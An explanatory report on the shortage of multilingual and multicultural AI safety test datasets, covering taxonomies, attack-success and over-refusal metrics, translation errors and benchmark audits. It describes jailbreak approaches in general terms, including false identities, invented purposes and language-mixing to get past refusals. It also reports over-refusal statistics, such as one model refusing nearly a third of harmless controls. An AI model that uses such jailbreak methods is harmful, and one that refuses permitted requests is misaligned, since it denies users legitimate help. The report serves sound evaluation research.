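# The shortage of multilingual and multicultural datasets for testing AI safety

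## What a multilingual safety dataset contains

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions in dozens of languages, but far better in some than in others. Their developers train them to refuse certain requests, such as for help with a fraud or a weapon. A safety dataset is a set of prompts (the messages a user sends to the model) with rules for judging the answers. Testers use it to check whether this training works. Most safety datasets are in English or were originally written in it. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) cites studies from 2023 that found models refused harmful requests less often in some languages than in English. Researchers therefore wanted separate tests for other languages, but good ones are scarce.

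### From a list of harms to a verdict

Work on a dataset starts with a harm taxonomy, a list of the categories of harm to cover. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes one that a large working group agreed on under MLCommons, an association that runs shared tests for the AI industry. It has twelve categories, among them violent crimes, privacy, hate, and specialized advice on health, law, money and elections. Each category has written rules for which answers are acceptable. An answer on violent crime, for example, may describe it but may not enable, encourage or endorse it. Nobody writes prompts for a harm that the taxonomy leaves out, so the choice of categories determines much of what the test can find.

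A category is too broad to test directly, so testers break it into behaviours, which are specific harmful acts or failures they try to bring out, such as helping with a named kind of fraud. The number of behaviours is usually a better guide to a dataset's breadth than the number of prompts. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) started with 200 behaviours from HarmBench, an established English collection, and produced 216,486 prompts in 60 languages by rewording, translating and swapping details. The dataset behind *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) is much smaller, with 100 English prompts and their 100 Somali counterparts. These pairs fall into seven categories. The largest has 20 pairs, but privacy and self-harm have only ten each, so any conclusion about how a model handles privacy in Somali rests on ten prompts.

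Some prompts are plain requests for something harmful. Others are attack prompts, which try to get the model to do what it would refuse if asked plainly, often by using a false identity or an invented purpose. Ghosh and colleagues ordered both kinds from outside suppliers, split evenly between an imagined "naive" user who simply asks and a "knowledgeable" one with a basic idea of how to mislead a chatbot. Neither represents an expert who adjusts the attack after every refusal, so a good grade is no evidence that a model would resist one. Half of the 24,000 prompts are for practice. The other half determines the official grade and stays confidential, because a developer who knows the prompts can train a model to pass them without making it safer.

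A dataset also needs benign controls, which are harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to "kill a python process" and wants to stop a program. A model that reacts to the word "kill" and misses the request will refuse. XSTest, the prompt set that *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) uses to measure such refusals, contains 250 safe prompts that look unsafe and 200 unsafe ones. All 200 SomaliBench prompts belong to harm categories, so a model that refused everything would look perfectly safe on it. Controls are also hard to translate. If a language's everyday verb for stopping a program has nothing to do with killing, a faithful translation of the python question no longer resembles a harmful prompt, so it can't test for mistaken refusals.

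A person or an LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's answers) labels each answer. Ghosh and colleagues use several models as judges, and people check a small share of the verdicts. Their guidelines allow a character in a story to urge an accomplice to rob a bank, but they don't allow the chatbot itself to urge a user to do so. General knowledge that any search engine would turn up is mostly fine. On medical, legal, financial and electoral questions, graders look only for a refusal or a disclaimer and don't check whether the advice is true. A chatbot that gave dangerously wrong advice about a fever would pass in that category if it added a line about seeing a doctor.

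### Attack success rate and over-refusal

Suppose a dataset in some language has 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones. The model gives unsafe answers to 12 of the harmful prompts, refuses 81, and returns something irrelevant or garbled for the other 7. It answers 82 of the harmless prompts and refuses 18. Two fractions follow:

Attack success rate = unsafe answers ÷ harmful prompts = 12 ÷ 100 = 12%

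Over-refusal rate = refused harmless prompts ÷ harmless prompts = 18 ÷ 100 = 18%

Strictly, the attack success rate is the share of attack prompts that draw an unsafe answer, but researchers often include plain harmful requests in the denominator too, as Neuwinger and colleagues do and as in the sum above. Over-refusal means declining or blocking a harmless request. Lower is better for both. The 7 garbled answers are cases of non-engagement, which keep the attack success rate down just as refusals would, though the model may only have failed to understand the question.

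A model can get either rate down to zero at the expense of the other. A model that refuses all 200 prompts has an attack success rate of 0% and an over-refusal rate of 100%, and a model that complies with everything has the reverse. Neuwinger and colleagues found a less extreme case when they tested two freely downloadable models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Both had an attack success rate of 0.4% on translated harmful prompts. On benign controls, made by keeping the sentence of a harmful prompt and swapping in innocent details, Qwen refused 3.5% and GPT-OSS refused 31.8%. Someone who saw only the attack success rates would call the models equally good, and might then give users one that refuses nearly a third of harmless requests of this sort.

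That 31.8% is probably too high because some of the dataset's labels are questionable. Safety experts fluent in 11 of the languages checked a sample of the prompts and agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones. They still considered some of the softened prompts harmful, so some of the refusals may have been right. Labeling problems alone are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one between Qwen and GPT-OSS, since both models were tested on the same controls, but both figures may still be inaccurate.

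Deciding which answers count as successful attacks also takes judgement, so two careful teams could report different success rates for the same answers. An answer that isn't a refusal is not always harmful, and *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* labels refusal and harm separately. When base models (models without training as chat assistants) answered unsafe prompts without refusing, an automatic grader marked 62% of the answers as harmful. Even that label included answers that only began to comply or merely repeated the request. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a test set for ten countries, counts an answer as a successful attack if it gives partial or indirect guidance, even if it contains nothing directly harmful.

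Some developers now report both how often a model helps with harmful requests and how often it refuses benign ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 covers 16 policy areas in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Without added instructions, the model had a "harmless response rate" of 94.67% on harmful requests, which means it helped to some degree with the other 5.33%. It refused no benign requests. With the standing instructions used on Anthropic's consumer website, it helped with 0.47% of harmful requests and refused 0.34% of benign ones. Results therefore depend on the set-up, and a business that builds its own product on the model without those instructions should not expect the website's figures. Anthropic also grades strictly. An answer that declined a request about illegal drugs and then gave advice on lowering the risk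 could still count as harmful if it included procedural detail. The totals combine all seven languages, so they don't show how the model performs in any one of them, such as Hindi.

### Another language, or another harm

Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) distinguishes multilingual weaknesses from multicultural ones, though people often use the two words interchangeably. The Forum is an industry body of AI developers, and CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. A multilingual weakness appears when the risk stays the same but the language changes, whether through translation, a dialect, a different script, or code-switching (mixing languages in one conversation or sentence). A multicultural weakness appears when local institutions, laws, norms or shared references change what is harmful.

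A multilingual safety dataset can contain both translated prompts and prompts written for one country, as two kinds of fraud in Korean show. In a phishing request, a user wants a message that will trick people into giving up their bank details. The crime and the kind of victim are the same in Korean as in English, so a tester can translate the prompt and compare whether the model refuses in both languages. Other frauds exploit *jeonse*, the Korean system in which a tenant gives the landlord a very large deposit instead of monthly rent and gets it back when the lease ends. A swindler who hides existing debts on the property can take a deposit that the tenant will never recover. Writing a prompt about this fraud requires knowing how Koreans rent homes, and translating generic English prompts about scams would not produce it, which is why Choi and colleagues include it among the items they wrote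 only for Korea.

A prompt written in Korean about the Korean housing market has no natural English equivalent, so if a model fails on it, a tester cannot easily tell whether the language or the subject caused the failure. Translated prompts allow a cleaner comparison between languages, but they miss harms that English speakers never thought of. A dataset for Korean users needs both kinds of prompt.

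Culture can also change the meaning of a correctly translated word. Yong and colleagues point out that in South-East Asia, "banana" is an insult for people of Asian descent whom the speaker accuses of becoming Westernised. A grader who didn't know this would miss the insult. The severity of a harmful response can also depend on where it is used. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a country with few controls on access to biological materials, where information that would be low-risk elsewhere might give an attacker real help. The Forum's brief recommends testing for language and culture separately and then together, since a model may do well on a language test but fail when the same exchange relies on local idiom or local authority figures.

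### What "low-resource" measures

A low-resource language is one with little digital text for training, however many people speak it. Many of these languages have few speakers, but Bengali has 232 million native speakers, compared with 133 million for Russian. These are 2026 figures from Ethnologue, a catalogue of the world's languages, as reported in the online *List of languages by number of native speakers*. Yet W3Techs' *Usage of Bengali as content language broken down by web panels* (2026) finds Bengali on less than 0.1% of the websites whose language has been identified. Websites are a rough proxy for training text, which also comes from books and other archives, but the mismatch is too large for that to explain.

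*The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer et al., 2025) reports that the resources available for a language are out of proportion to its number of speakers and tend to reflect historical access to technology and money. About 1,500 of some 7,000 living languages have easily accessible data, and much of it is too poor to train on. Weak commercial incentives, thin institutional support and political repression, past or present, limit the supply. Researchers who work on languages with little data are often short of computing power too, so even testing an existing model can strain their budgets.

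The shortage also tends to perpetuate itself. Developers increasingly train models on text that other models have written, and they use models to grade the results. Both methods work best in languages the models already handle well, so a team building a safety dataset in Bengali may find machine translators, LLM judges and other common labour-saving tools less reliable than they would be in French.

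Bengali has plenty of speakers who could write the prompts. It has more native speakers than Russian, and they know which frauds are current and which words are hurtful. A language with plenty of text can still lack safety datasets, because web pages and newspaper archives accumulate without anyone planning a test, while someone has to write the harmful prompts, the benign controls and the rules for judging the answers specifically for that purpose.

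## How little existing datasets cover

Few safety datasets cover languages other than English. In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024) tried to list every publicly downloadable safety dataset. They began with 44 they already knew of, asked other researchers for more, and followed the references in each paper. By December 2024 they had found 144. Of these, 113 (78.5%) are entirely in English and ten are entirely in Chinese. Arabic, French, Hindi, Korean and Swedish have one dataset each, and the other 16 combine English with at least one more language.

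The list uses a broad definition of safety. It includes 33 datasets on social bias and 23 on moral and social values, which would not show whether a model helps with fraud. It leaves out datasets that companies keep private, so a developer may have tests in Hindi that nobody else can see.

### Mostly English research

Research papers show the same imbalance. Yong and colleagues searched the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) for papers from 2020 to 2024 with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract. They reviewed nearly 300, discarded the 28% unrelated to language model safety, and recorded which languages the rest studied. English appeared about ten times as often as Chinese, the second most common language. English-only papers outnumbered papers that included any other language by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. Research on other languages also grew,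 but most of the growth was in English-only work.

Many languages appear only in papers that cover a large group. Afrikaans, for example, appears in only one paper, which covers about 30 languages and so can give little space to each. Of the English-only papers, 50.6% never mention that they studied English, while every paper on another language names that language. A reader of one of these English papers could easily assume that a new defence against attack prompts also works in Hindi, even though nobody has tested this.

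The ten-to-one ratio is approximate. Yong and colleagues chose ACL because they thought its papers covered more languages than those at other AI conferences, so the field as a whole may focus even more on English. But their keywords would miss a paper on hate speech in Amharic, for example, if it never used the word "safety", and there are many such papers.

Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, searched additional databases and conferences and got a similar result. Of 207 safety studies, 189 were wholly or mainly about English, and only 18 meaningfully tested low-resource languages. The true share testing low-resource languages seems more likely to be higher than lower, because the search covered only publications in English and would have missed, for example, a study of Javanese published in Indonesian.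 Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues argue instead that this limitation means the true share is probably lower.

Developers reported little multilingual safety work either. Yong and colleagues looked at the top models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users vote for the answers they prefer. Of the 24 models with a published technical report, 20 worked in many languages, but only 5 reports described multilingual safety training and attack testing. Companies may test more than they publish, and the count dates from May 2025. A new count would probably be higher. By July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum was describing industry practices for multilingual tests, partly because English-only tests can miss technical knowledge that exists mainly in other languages. Anthropic now publishes safety results for seven languages.

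### 111 languages, most of them barely covered

*Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) reviews 43 studies published up to June 2025, whose datasets include 111 languages. More than 100 of these languages appear in a single dataset of machine-translated trolley problems (moral puzzles about whom to save from a runaway tram), so a language can be counted among the 111 without having any prompts about fraud or self-harm. Röttger and colleagues also list one machine-translated dataset with 106 languages, and their other 143 datasets together cover only 31.

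The rest of the coverage is uneven. Chinese appears in 22 of the datasets that Krasnodębska and colleagues reviewed, French in 19 and Italian in 18, while Burmese, Nyanja and Tagalog appear in one each. Nearly 85% of the datasets include an Indo-European language, such as Spanish, Russian or Hindi. Fewer than 11% include a Dravidian language, such as Tamil or Telugu, and fewer than 11% include a Turkic language, such as Turkish or Kazakh. Only 7.7% include any language with virtually no digital text.

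### Scoring the benchmarks

Counts like these don't measure how carefully a dataset was made. Mustafa and Wu (2026) tried to do so in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*. They collected 37 benchmarks (published tests for comparing models) from 2019 to 2026, of which 27 test safety and 10 test capabilities such as reasoning or reading comprehension. They gave each benchmark 0, 1 or 2 points on each of up to nine dimensions, and the table shows the averages.

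| Dimension | What earns 2 points | Safety average | Capability average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native data | Most material comes from the language itself | 1.07 | 0.90 |
| Dialect and code-switching | The test varies them deliberately | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Scarce text | The makers have a method for coping with it | 1.33 | 1.70 |
| Cultural adaptation | The design is local from the outset | 0.96 | 1.30 |
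| Local harm categories | The makers derive them locally | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| Community validation | Speakers take part throughout | 0.78 | 1.20 |
| Results by language | Full breakdown with analysis | 1.44 | 1.80 |
| Over-refusal | The makers measure it on harmless inputs | 0.93 | not scored |
| Practical use | The benchmark runs in a live service | 0.78 | not scored |

Safety benchmarks do worst on dialect and code-switching. Eighteen of the 27 score zero because they use only the standard written language, and only three get the full score. Two of those, RabakBench and SGToxicGuard, are for Singapore, where people mix English, Malay, Tamil and Chinese dialects in the same sentence and the government has funded AI safety. The third, CSRT, mixes languages within a prompt to get past a model's refusals. Mustafa and Wu found no comparable safety benchmark for South Asia or West Africa, where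 code-switching is just as common.

Only five safety benchmarks measure over-refusal systematically, and one of those is in English only.

Only 7 of the 27 safety benchmarks focus on low-resource languages, compared with 9 of the 10 capability benchmarks. Mustafa and Wu conclude that capability testers are more used to collecting original material in these languages. That is plausible, but the comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because they included the capability benchmarks as examples of method. Several, such as AfriQA, BharatBench and AmericasNLI, were created specifically to test languages of Africa, India or the Americas. A random sample of capability benchmarks would surely contain far more English. Still, the nine benchmarks show that people can write test questions in low-resource languages, so a lack of that ability can't explain the lack of safety tests.

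The scores are also not very reliable. One of the two reviewers scored all 37 benchmarks, and the other rescored 12 of them from summaries of the papers, without seeing the first scores. They gave the same score in 51% of cases. Kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect), was 0.43 overall, but only 0.21 for native data and for dialect and code-switching. The reviewers went back to the papers to settle their 48 disagreements. They also made the definitions of the four dimensions with the lowest agreement more precise and applied the new definitions to every benchmark.

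This probably made the final scores more consistent, but the kappa figures predate the revision, and nobody has double-scored the whole set. A stricter or more lenient reader might well change some benchmarks' dialect scores from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1, so the figure of 18 is approximate. The count of 7 out of 27 is more reliable because it depends mainly on which languages a benchmark covers.

### Three kinds of scarcity

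Mustafa and Wu distinguish three kinds of scarcity that people often lump together as "low-resource". Data scarcity is a lack of text for training models. Evaluation scarcity is a lack of tests designed for the language. Institutional scarcity is a lack of research centres, trained graders and community members with a say in how tests are made. A language can have one without the others. Bengali, for example, is still short of digital text but now has two safety benchmarks of its own, BanglaGuard and BengaliMoralBench. Such benchmarks tend to appear where institutions have invested in them.

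In much of Africa, both text and institutions are scarce. In *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) assessed which of the continent's more than 2,000 languages are ready for a safety benchmark. They considered how much text a language has, how well models translate into it, how many people speak it, and whether any country where people speak it has a national AI policy. They rated 15 languages fully ready, including Hausa, Swahili, Somali and Nyanja, 10 mostly ready, and 33 "emerging". They put the rest in a bottom group that needs basic support first, because those languages are missing from FLORES-200, a translation test covering 200 languages.

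"Ready" means only that a team would have something to work with. Nyanja is in the top group but appears in only one of the datasets Krasnodębska and colleagues reviewed. A national AI policy is also a doubtful sign of readiness. Azime and colleagues found that only 12 of 54 African countries had one and that Kenya was still drafting one. Yet *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) reports that Kenya's AI safety institute has already contributed Swahili tests to an international exercise.

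Central Asia, the Indigenous languages of the Americas and much of sub-Saharan Africa are largely absent from the safety tests that Mustafa and Wu reviewed. Their review describes the field as of late 2025, and they may have missed work published in other languages or at regional conferences. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) list some further datasets in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, their review of 50 studies. Qorgau covers Kazakh and Russian, IndicSafe and IndicJR cover South Asian languages, and SEA-SafeguardBench covers South-East Asia. ML-Bench tests 14 languages against regional regulations.

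They discuss only three datasets for Africa. Uhura mainly tests whether models answer truthfully, and the other two are UbuntuGuard and LSR, a small test of refusals in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala. Africa has a few more, including AfriHate, which collects hate speech in 15 languages, but Lemofouet and colleagues still consider African languages badly under-represented. Translation remains the main way to make datasets, in Africa and elsewhere.

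### What a language count hides

A dataset that covers 14 languages may cover some of them badly, and the total doesn't show which. Onuoha and colleagues therefore went through 20 datasets language by language, looking only at Hausa, Swahili and French. They found ten sets of Swahili material, eight of French and seven of Hausa. Swahili has the most sets, but four of them draw on the same pool of tweets, which different teams relabelled for different purposes. One of the four has 101,014 items, all from three earlier collections. A developer who tested a model on two of these sets might take the second result as confirmation of the first, even though many of the tweets were the same.

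Some published datasets are partly or wholly missing online. The paper on TukaBench, a set of test prompts in African languages, describes 986 items in Hausa, but the online version has 300. NaijaOffens is supposed to include 17,150 labelled tweets, but the folder listed for them doesn't exist. Counts based on the papers alone would overstate how much data is available.

Missing kinds of harm are harder to spot. Onuoha and colleagues sorted the material into hate speech, harassment, self-harm, extremism, sexual content and misinformation. French and Swahili each have original material for four of the six categories, but Hausa has it only for hate speech and harassment. The amount of text in a language doesn't fully explain the pattern. Swahili has original data on misinformation and French has none, because one team collected Swahili and mixed-language tweets about an election. The tests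 from Kenya's safety institute cover fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which are outside the six categories. Someone who heard that the institute had tested models in Swahili might wrongly assume it had checked for hate speech or self-harm.

Datasets can also cover a language in only one of its scripts. All the Hausa material uses the Latin alphabet, although people also write Hausa in Ajami, a script derived from Arabic. Even where the text is suitable, the labels may not be reliable. Only 6 of the 25 sets have a published figure for how closely human graders agreed in that language.

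Testers also can't easily combine several small datasets into a better one. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that teams name and define harms too differently, with the number of categories ranging from one to 44 per dataset. Only 30% of the datasets they reviewed are explicitly described as containing attack prompts, so a tester who merged two of them might be mixing plain requests with disguised ones.

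The audit by Onuoha and colleagues covers only three languages, and a single person judged each set. But its starkest result leaves little room for interpretation, because none of the datasets has any Hausa material labelled as self-harm, even in translation. A developer who wanted to check how a chatbot answers a suicidal person in Hausa would have to look elsewhere or write the prompts.

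## Starting from English prompts: translation, adaptation and automatic generation

A team that needed Hausa prompts about self-harm would probably take an English set, run it through a machine translator, change the names and places, and ask Hausa speakers to correct the result. Of the 37 benchmarks that Mustafa and Wu reviewed, only eight consist entirely of native-authored text, which people wrote from the start in a language they grew up with. Two contain only translations, two contain only model-generated text, and the other 25 mix methods.

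Translation is cheap, but every step can introduce mistakes, and the people running a project often can't read the target language well enough to notice them.

### Choosing the English seeds

MultiJail, one of the first datasets of this kind, started from 315 English prompts, or seeds. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, took 15 from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 300 from a collection of conversations in which people had tried to get harmful answers out of Anthropic's models. They kept only the first sentence of each conversation. Native speakers translated the prompts into Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. A second group of native speakers checked a random sample, and the team aimed for more than 97% of it to pass.

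The translators were careful, but the choice of seeds had already determined which harms the dataset could cover. A fraud found only in Kenya could not appear in the Swahili version unless someone had tried it in English. Keeping only the first sentence also excluded attacks that build up over several messages. Adding an eleventh language would have produced 315 more prompts without covering any new behaviours.

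Gaps in the seeds also carry over to much larger datasets. Neuwinger and colleagues started from 200 HarmBench behaviours, none of which, by their own classification, is mainly about age discrimination, business secrets or exposing personal information. Their dataset therefore has nothing suitable for testing any of these in any of its 60 languages.

### Translators that refuse, soften or drift

A chatbot can translate more fluently than a dedicated translation program, but developers train chatbots to avoid harmful text, which safety tests include on purpose. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2023) ran into this problem when they built *SafetyBench*, a test of 11,435 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English. They tried translating with ChatGPT, which sometimes refused and sometimes turned an unsafe answer option into a safe one. Such a change is worse than a refusal because it is harder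 to spot, and the question may now have two correct answers, one of which is still marked wrong.

Zhang and colleagues switched to a commercial translation service from Baidu, the Chinese search company. They dropped the "Sensitive Topics" category, because the right answer to a political question might differ between Chinese and English settings, and removed individual questions whose answers might depend on culture. This made the two versions easier to compare, but they match partly because the questions on which they would have differed are gone.

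More recent teams have also had to plan for models refusing to translate prompts. Ning, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LinguaSafe*, told their translation model that the prompts were only for safety tests and that it must not soften them. If the model still refused to translate a prompt, it had to reply with a fixed sentence, which made refusals easy to find.

Machine translators can also drift into the wrong language. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that several governments' AI safety institutes ran together in ten languages. Canada's institute prepared the Cantonese prompts and wanted them in Hong Kong Cantonese, written in traditional Chinese characters. Cantonese has over 85 million native speakers, but it is mainly spoken and has no standard written form. Microsoft's translator kept confusing it with Mandarin, which shares much of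 its vocabulary but has different grammar, and mixed in the simplified characters used in mainland China. There were only about 150 prompts, but a native speaker had to correct the output heavily.

A program that only checks whether a translation is in Chinese would miss Mandarin text that a Cantonese reader would notice immediately. A project that translated prompts into 40 languages without native reviewers might therefore publish a "Cantonese" test that was largely Mandarin. A good score on that test would be weak evidence of how a model treats someone who writes as people in Hong Kong speak.

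A correct translation may still not sound like what a user would type. The same institute translated its prompts into formal Farsi, but Vij and colleagues point out that Farsi speakers might well chat with a model in informal Farsi, which differs substantially from the formal language.

### Names, places and laws

After translation, a prompt may still refer to people, places and institutions that make little sense in the new setting. One of the Telugu prompts in the joint test asked about the family of a man in Yokohama, because part of the material came from a Japanese dataset. In Farsi, leaving English names untranslated mixed two scripts that run in opposite directions. In Cantonese, the models often failed to recognise people from the Chinese versions of their names and gave irrelevant replies, which can be mistaken for safe behaviour because they do not engage with the prompt.

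Laws are harder to adapt than names. One copyright prompt, about T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, was meant to test whether a model would help a user break the law. The Canadian institute had translated it for Hong Kong but judged the answers by the laws and norms that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Eliot died in 1965, and the copyright in all his work expired in Canada on 1 January 2016. Helping the user would not have broken the law there, so the prompt no longer tested anything. It would still work in Britain, where copyright lasts for 70 years after an author's death.

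Better translation alone wouldn't have solved this, because someone had to know which country's law applied and when Eliot's copyright ran out there. If the team substitutes a poet whose work is still in copyright, a model may know much less of that poet's work than of Eliot's and fail to help for lack of knowledge. The more a team adapts a prompt, the less certain it can be that the two versions are equally hard. Vij and colleagues still recommend adapting names, places and literary references, though they accept that full equivalence between languages is difficult to achieve even if people rewrite every prompt.

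### How LinguaSafe corrects its translations

Ning and colleagues have the most elaborate correction procedure of the benchmarks that Mustafa and Wu reviewed. Their dataset has about 45,000 entries in 12 languages, including Hungarian and Malay. Some come from local websites and forums, and others from English safety datasets. For the English ones the aim is transcreation, which means rewriting a prompt so that it has the same purpose and force in another language and culture. The procedure has four steps:

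1. Google Translate or a language model produces a first version.
2. A language model lists the errors and marks each as critical, major or minor. It also scores, from 0 to 1, how well the prompt would still work as a safety test. If an accurate translation and a working test conflict, the working test takes priority.
3. If the score is too low, a model rewrites the prompt with the list of errors in front of it.
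4. Native or near-native speakers review the results, correct them and record how confident they are. A second reviewer looks at 10% or more of the entries. Safety and cultural experts look at a random 5% and at those with low confidence.

Ning and colleagues measured the effect on a random sample of 500 entries. When a language model translated without these steps, 71% of the Bengali prompts and 36% of the Malay ones contained errors. After the full procedure, the error rates were 12% and 3%. In a dataset the size of MultiJail, that would reduce the number of faulty Bengali prompts from about 224 to 38.

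This is a large improvement and seems unlikely to be due to chance, but about one Bengali prompt in eight still contains an error. The percentages don't separate trivial errors from ones that change what a prompt asks for, and the team reported them for only two languages. A newer translation model would probably start from a lower error rate.

The instructions are also biased, because they let reviewers make a prompt more harmful than the English original but never less. This rule guards against softening, which was a problem with ChatGPT in SafetyBench. But if reviewers often made prompts more harmful, the Bengali test would be somewhat harsher than the English one, and a model could do worse in Bengali for that reason alone.

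### LinguaSafe's results

Ning and colleagues tested nine models, all now at least a generation old. Their "vulnerability score" combines a multiple-choice test of whether a model recognises harmful prompts with a measure of how often it gives unsafe answers. A lower score means a safer model. The table shows scores for four of the models in seven of the languages.

| Model | English | Arabic | Thai | Korean | Hungarian | Malay | Bengali |
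|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.95 | 6.97 | 5.93 | 20.13 | 28.27 | 26.56 | 24.00 |
| GPT-4o | 15.60 | 18.91 | 18.64 | 28.23 | 30.47 | 19.92 | 24.47 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 26.61 | 32.92 | 31.91 | 31.95 | 31.55 | 30.01 | 30.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.70 | 33.16 | 38.68 | 31.00 | 34.28 | 33.02 | 47.02 |

The team writes that most models do significantly better in English than in other languages. Eight of the nine score better in English than on average across the 12 languages. But English is the best language for only four of them, and Llama 3.1 8B does better in Korean, Malay and Arabic than in English. The amount of text in a language doesn't predict the results well either. GPT-4o does much worse in Hungarian than in Malay, although Hungarian has more text online.

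The team also tested the models on harmless prompts as a control. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which looks safer in Arabic and Thai than in English, also reacted to these at a high rate in those two languages. Ning and colleagues suggest that its training may have included too few borderline examples in Arabic and Thai. Some of its apparent safety in Arabic may therefore be indiscriminate caution. Some of Claude's figures are also probably wrong, because its 12 language scores average 15.5 but the paper gives its average as 11.98.

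### From thousands of prompts to millions

Having people review a million prompts is too expensive, so models do most of the checking for the largest datasets. In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) assembled 1.91 million samples in 17 languages, mostly to train guardrails, separate filters that flag or block harmful prompts and answers. They made a further 29,000 samples for testing. About 77% of the training samples are machine translations of WildGuardMix, an English dataset, and the rest are real conversations between people and chatbots.

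Language models also labelled the English samples. Two judged each sample separately, and a third helped settle disagreements. The team then copied each label onto every translation of that sample. A mistake in an English label is therefore repeated in every other language, and a correct label can become wrong if the translation changes the meaning.

Kumar and colleagues had the budget to check 50 samples per language, with three people rating each. The translations averaged 81 out of 100 for quality. The raters nearly always gave the English text and its translation the same label, with a Krippendorff's alpha (an agreement measure similar to kappa) of 0.94. The same people labelled both versions, which would have made it easier to be consistent. Agreement between raters was much lower, at 0.46. So the translations mostly kept whatever harm the raters saw in the original, but the raters often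 disagreed about whether there was any.

The team divided the fifty samples between training and test data, harmful and harmless labels, and prompts and answers, which leaves about six for each combination. A check that small would reveal a translator that was generally bad at Thai, but it would probably miss one that handled ordinary Thai well and got drug slang wrong. *PL-Guard* (2025), a paper on safety tests in Polish, one of PolyGuard's languages, raises a similar concern about models that rely on machine-translated data.

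*CultureGuard* (2025) describes a dataset of 386,661 samples in nine languages, including English, that was also built from an English dataset. According to Mustafa and Wu, a language model first adapts the English text to another culture, and a machine translator then translates it. For example, an American Social Security number becomes a number from Aadhaar, India's national identity system, which makes a prompt about identity theft more realistic for an Indian user. But the team kept the English dataset's list of risks, so local institutions appear only in harms that the list already covered. Mustafa and Wu gave *CultureGuard* no points for community validation.

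In October 2026 Neuwinger and colleagues published a pipeline that gets around the problem of translators that refuse. A model first takes out the words that make a prompt harmful and leaves labelled blanks in their place. A request about a particular illegal drug becomes a request about some illicit substance, to be named later. The sentence that remains is harmless enough for a model to translate. Another step then fills the blanks directly in the new language, in one of three ways:

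- General harmful terms produce a translated version of the original request.
- Harmless terms produce a benign control with almost the same wording.
- Local groups, events or institutions produce a localised version.

For the localised version, the model uses a "cultural card" that it has compiled for that language, which lists such groups, events and institutions and describes how people talk about them. In one example from the dataset, the English prompt is about a hiring manager who is prejudiced against women over 35. The general Swiss German version is about older people, and the localised one is about asylum seekers. Asylum is actively debated in Switzerland, but the localised prompt is about a different prejudice and no longer involves discrimination against women.

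This method turned 2,500 English seeds into more than 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages. A model from a different family checked the prompts and rejected only about 1% of the general harmful ones, but it accepted just 52% of the benign controls. Localising was harder still, because only 28% of the sentences had a blank that a local name would fit. Localised prompts make up about 5% of the total, so most of the dataset is still translated English with the details varied.

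Reviewers rated a sample 4.43 out of 5 for naturalness and 4.46 for cultural fit, though they disputed many of the "harmless" labels. These scores are high, but each language had only one or two raters. When the team kept the wording fixed and changed only the names, the localised and general versions succeeded about equally often. However, fewer than half of the behaviours that worked in either version worked in both, so testing with only the general versions would have missed some failures.

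### Whether strong models end the shortage

Having one model write a million fluent prompts and another check them may not end the shortage, because the second model can only catch problems that its training covers and the first model's doesn't. Suppose a new Hausa insult circulates mainly in voice messages and is missing from both models' training data. The generator won't use it in a prompt, the judge won't flag its absence, and the dataset will pass every check. Using models from different companies helps with the quirks of one company's training, but much less with gaps that all the models share because so little text exists.

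Neuwinger and colleagues tried to address this problem by using one of Google's models to write the prompts and one of OpenAI's to judge the answers. When they regraded 5,000 answers with two judges from another model family, the main results pointed the same way. They also acknowledge that the model that sorted the prompts into harm categories and the one that judged the answers share any blind spots their family has. They dropped an automatic grammar check from an earlier version of their pipeline after an audit in German showed that most of the errors it flagged were not errors and that it sometimes introduced new ones. They discovered this because they could check the German, and a similar fault could easily go unnoticed in a language that nobody on the team reads.

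Other datasets show signs of the same problem. Ning and colleagues collected text from local websites and forums, then used two automatic filters, Llama Guard 3 and a version of MD-Judge, to select the harmful text. Kumar and colleagues chose not to use Llama Guard 3 on their real conversations because it performs poorly on multilingual text. In their tests, a version of MD-Judge scored 85 out of 100 at detecting toxic English and 39 on the same benchmark in other languages. Filters like these are most likely to discard local expressions they don't recognise, which are the main reason for collecting local text.

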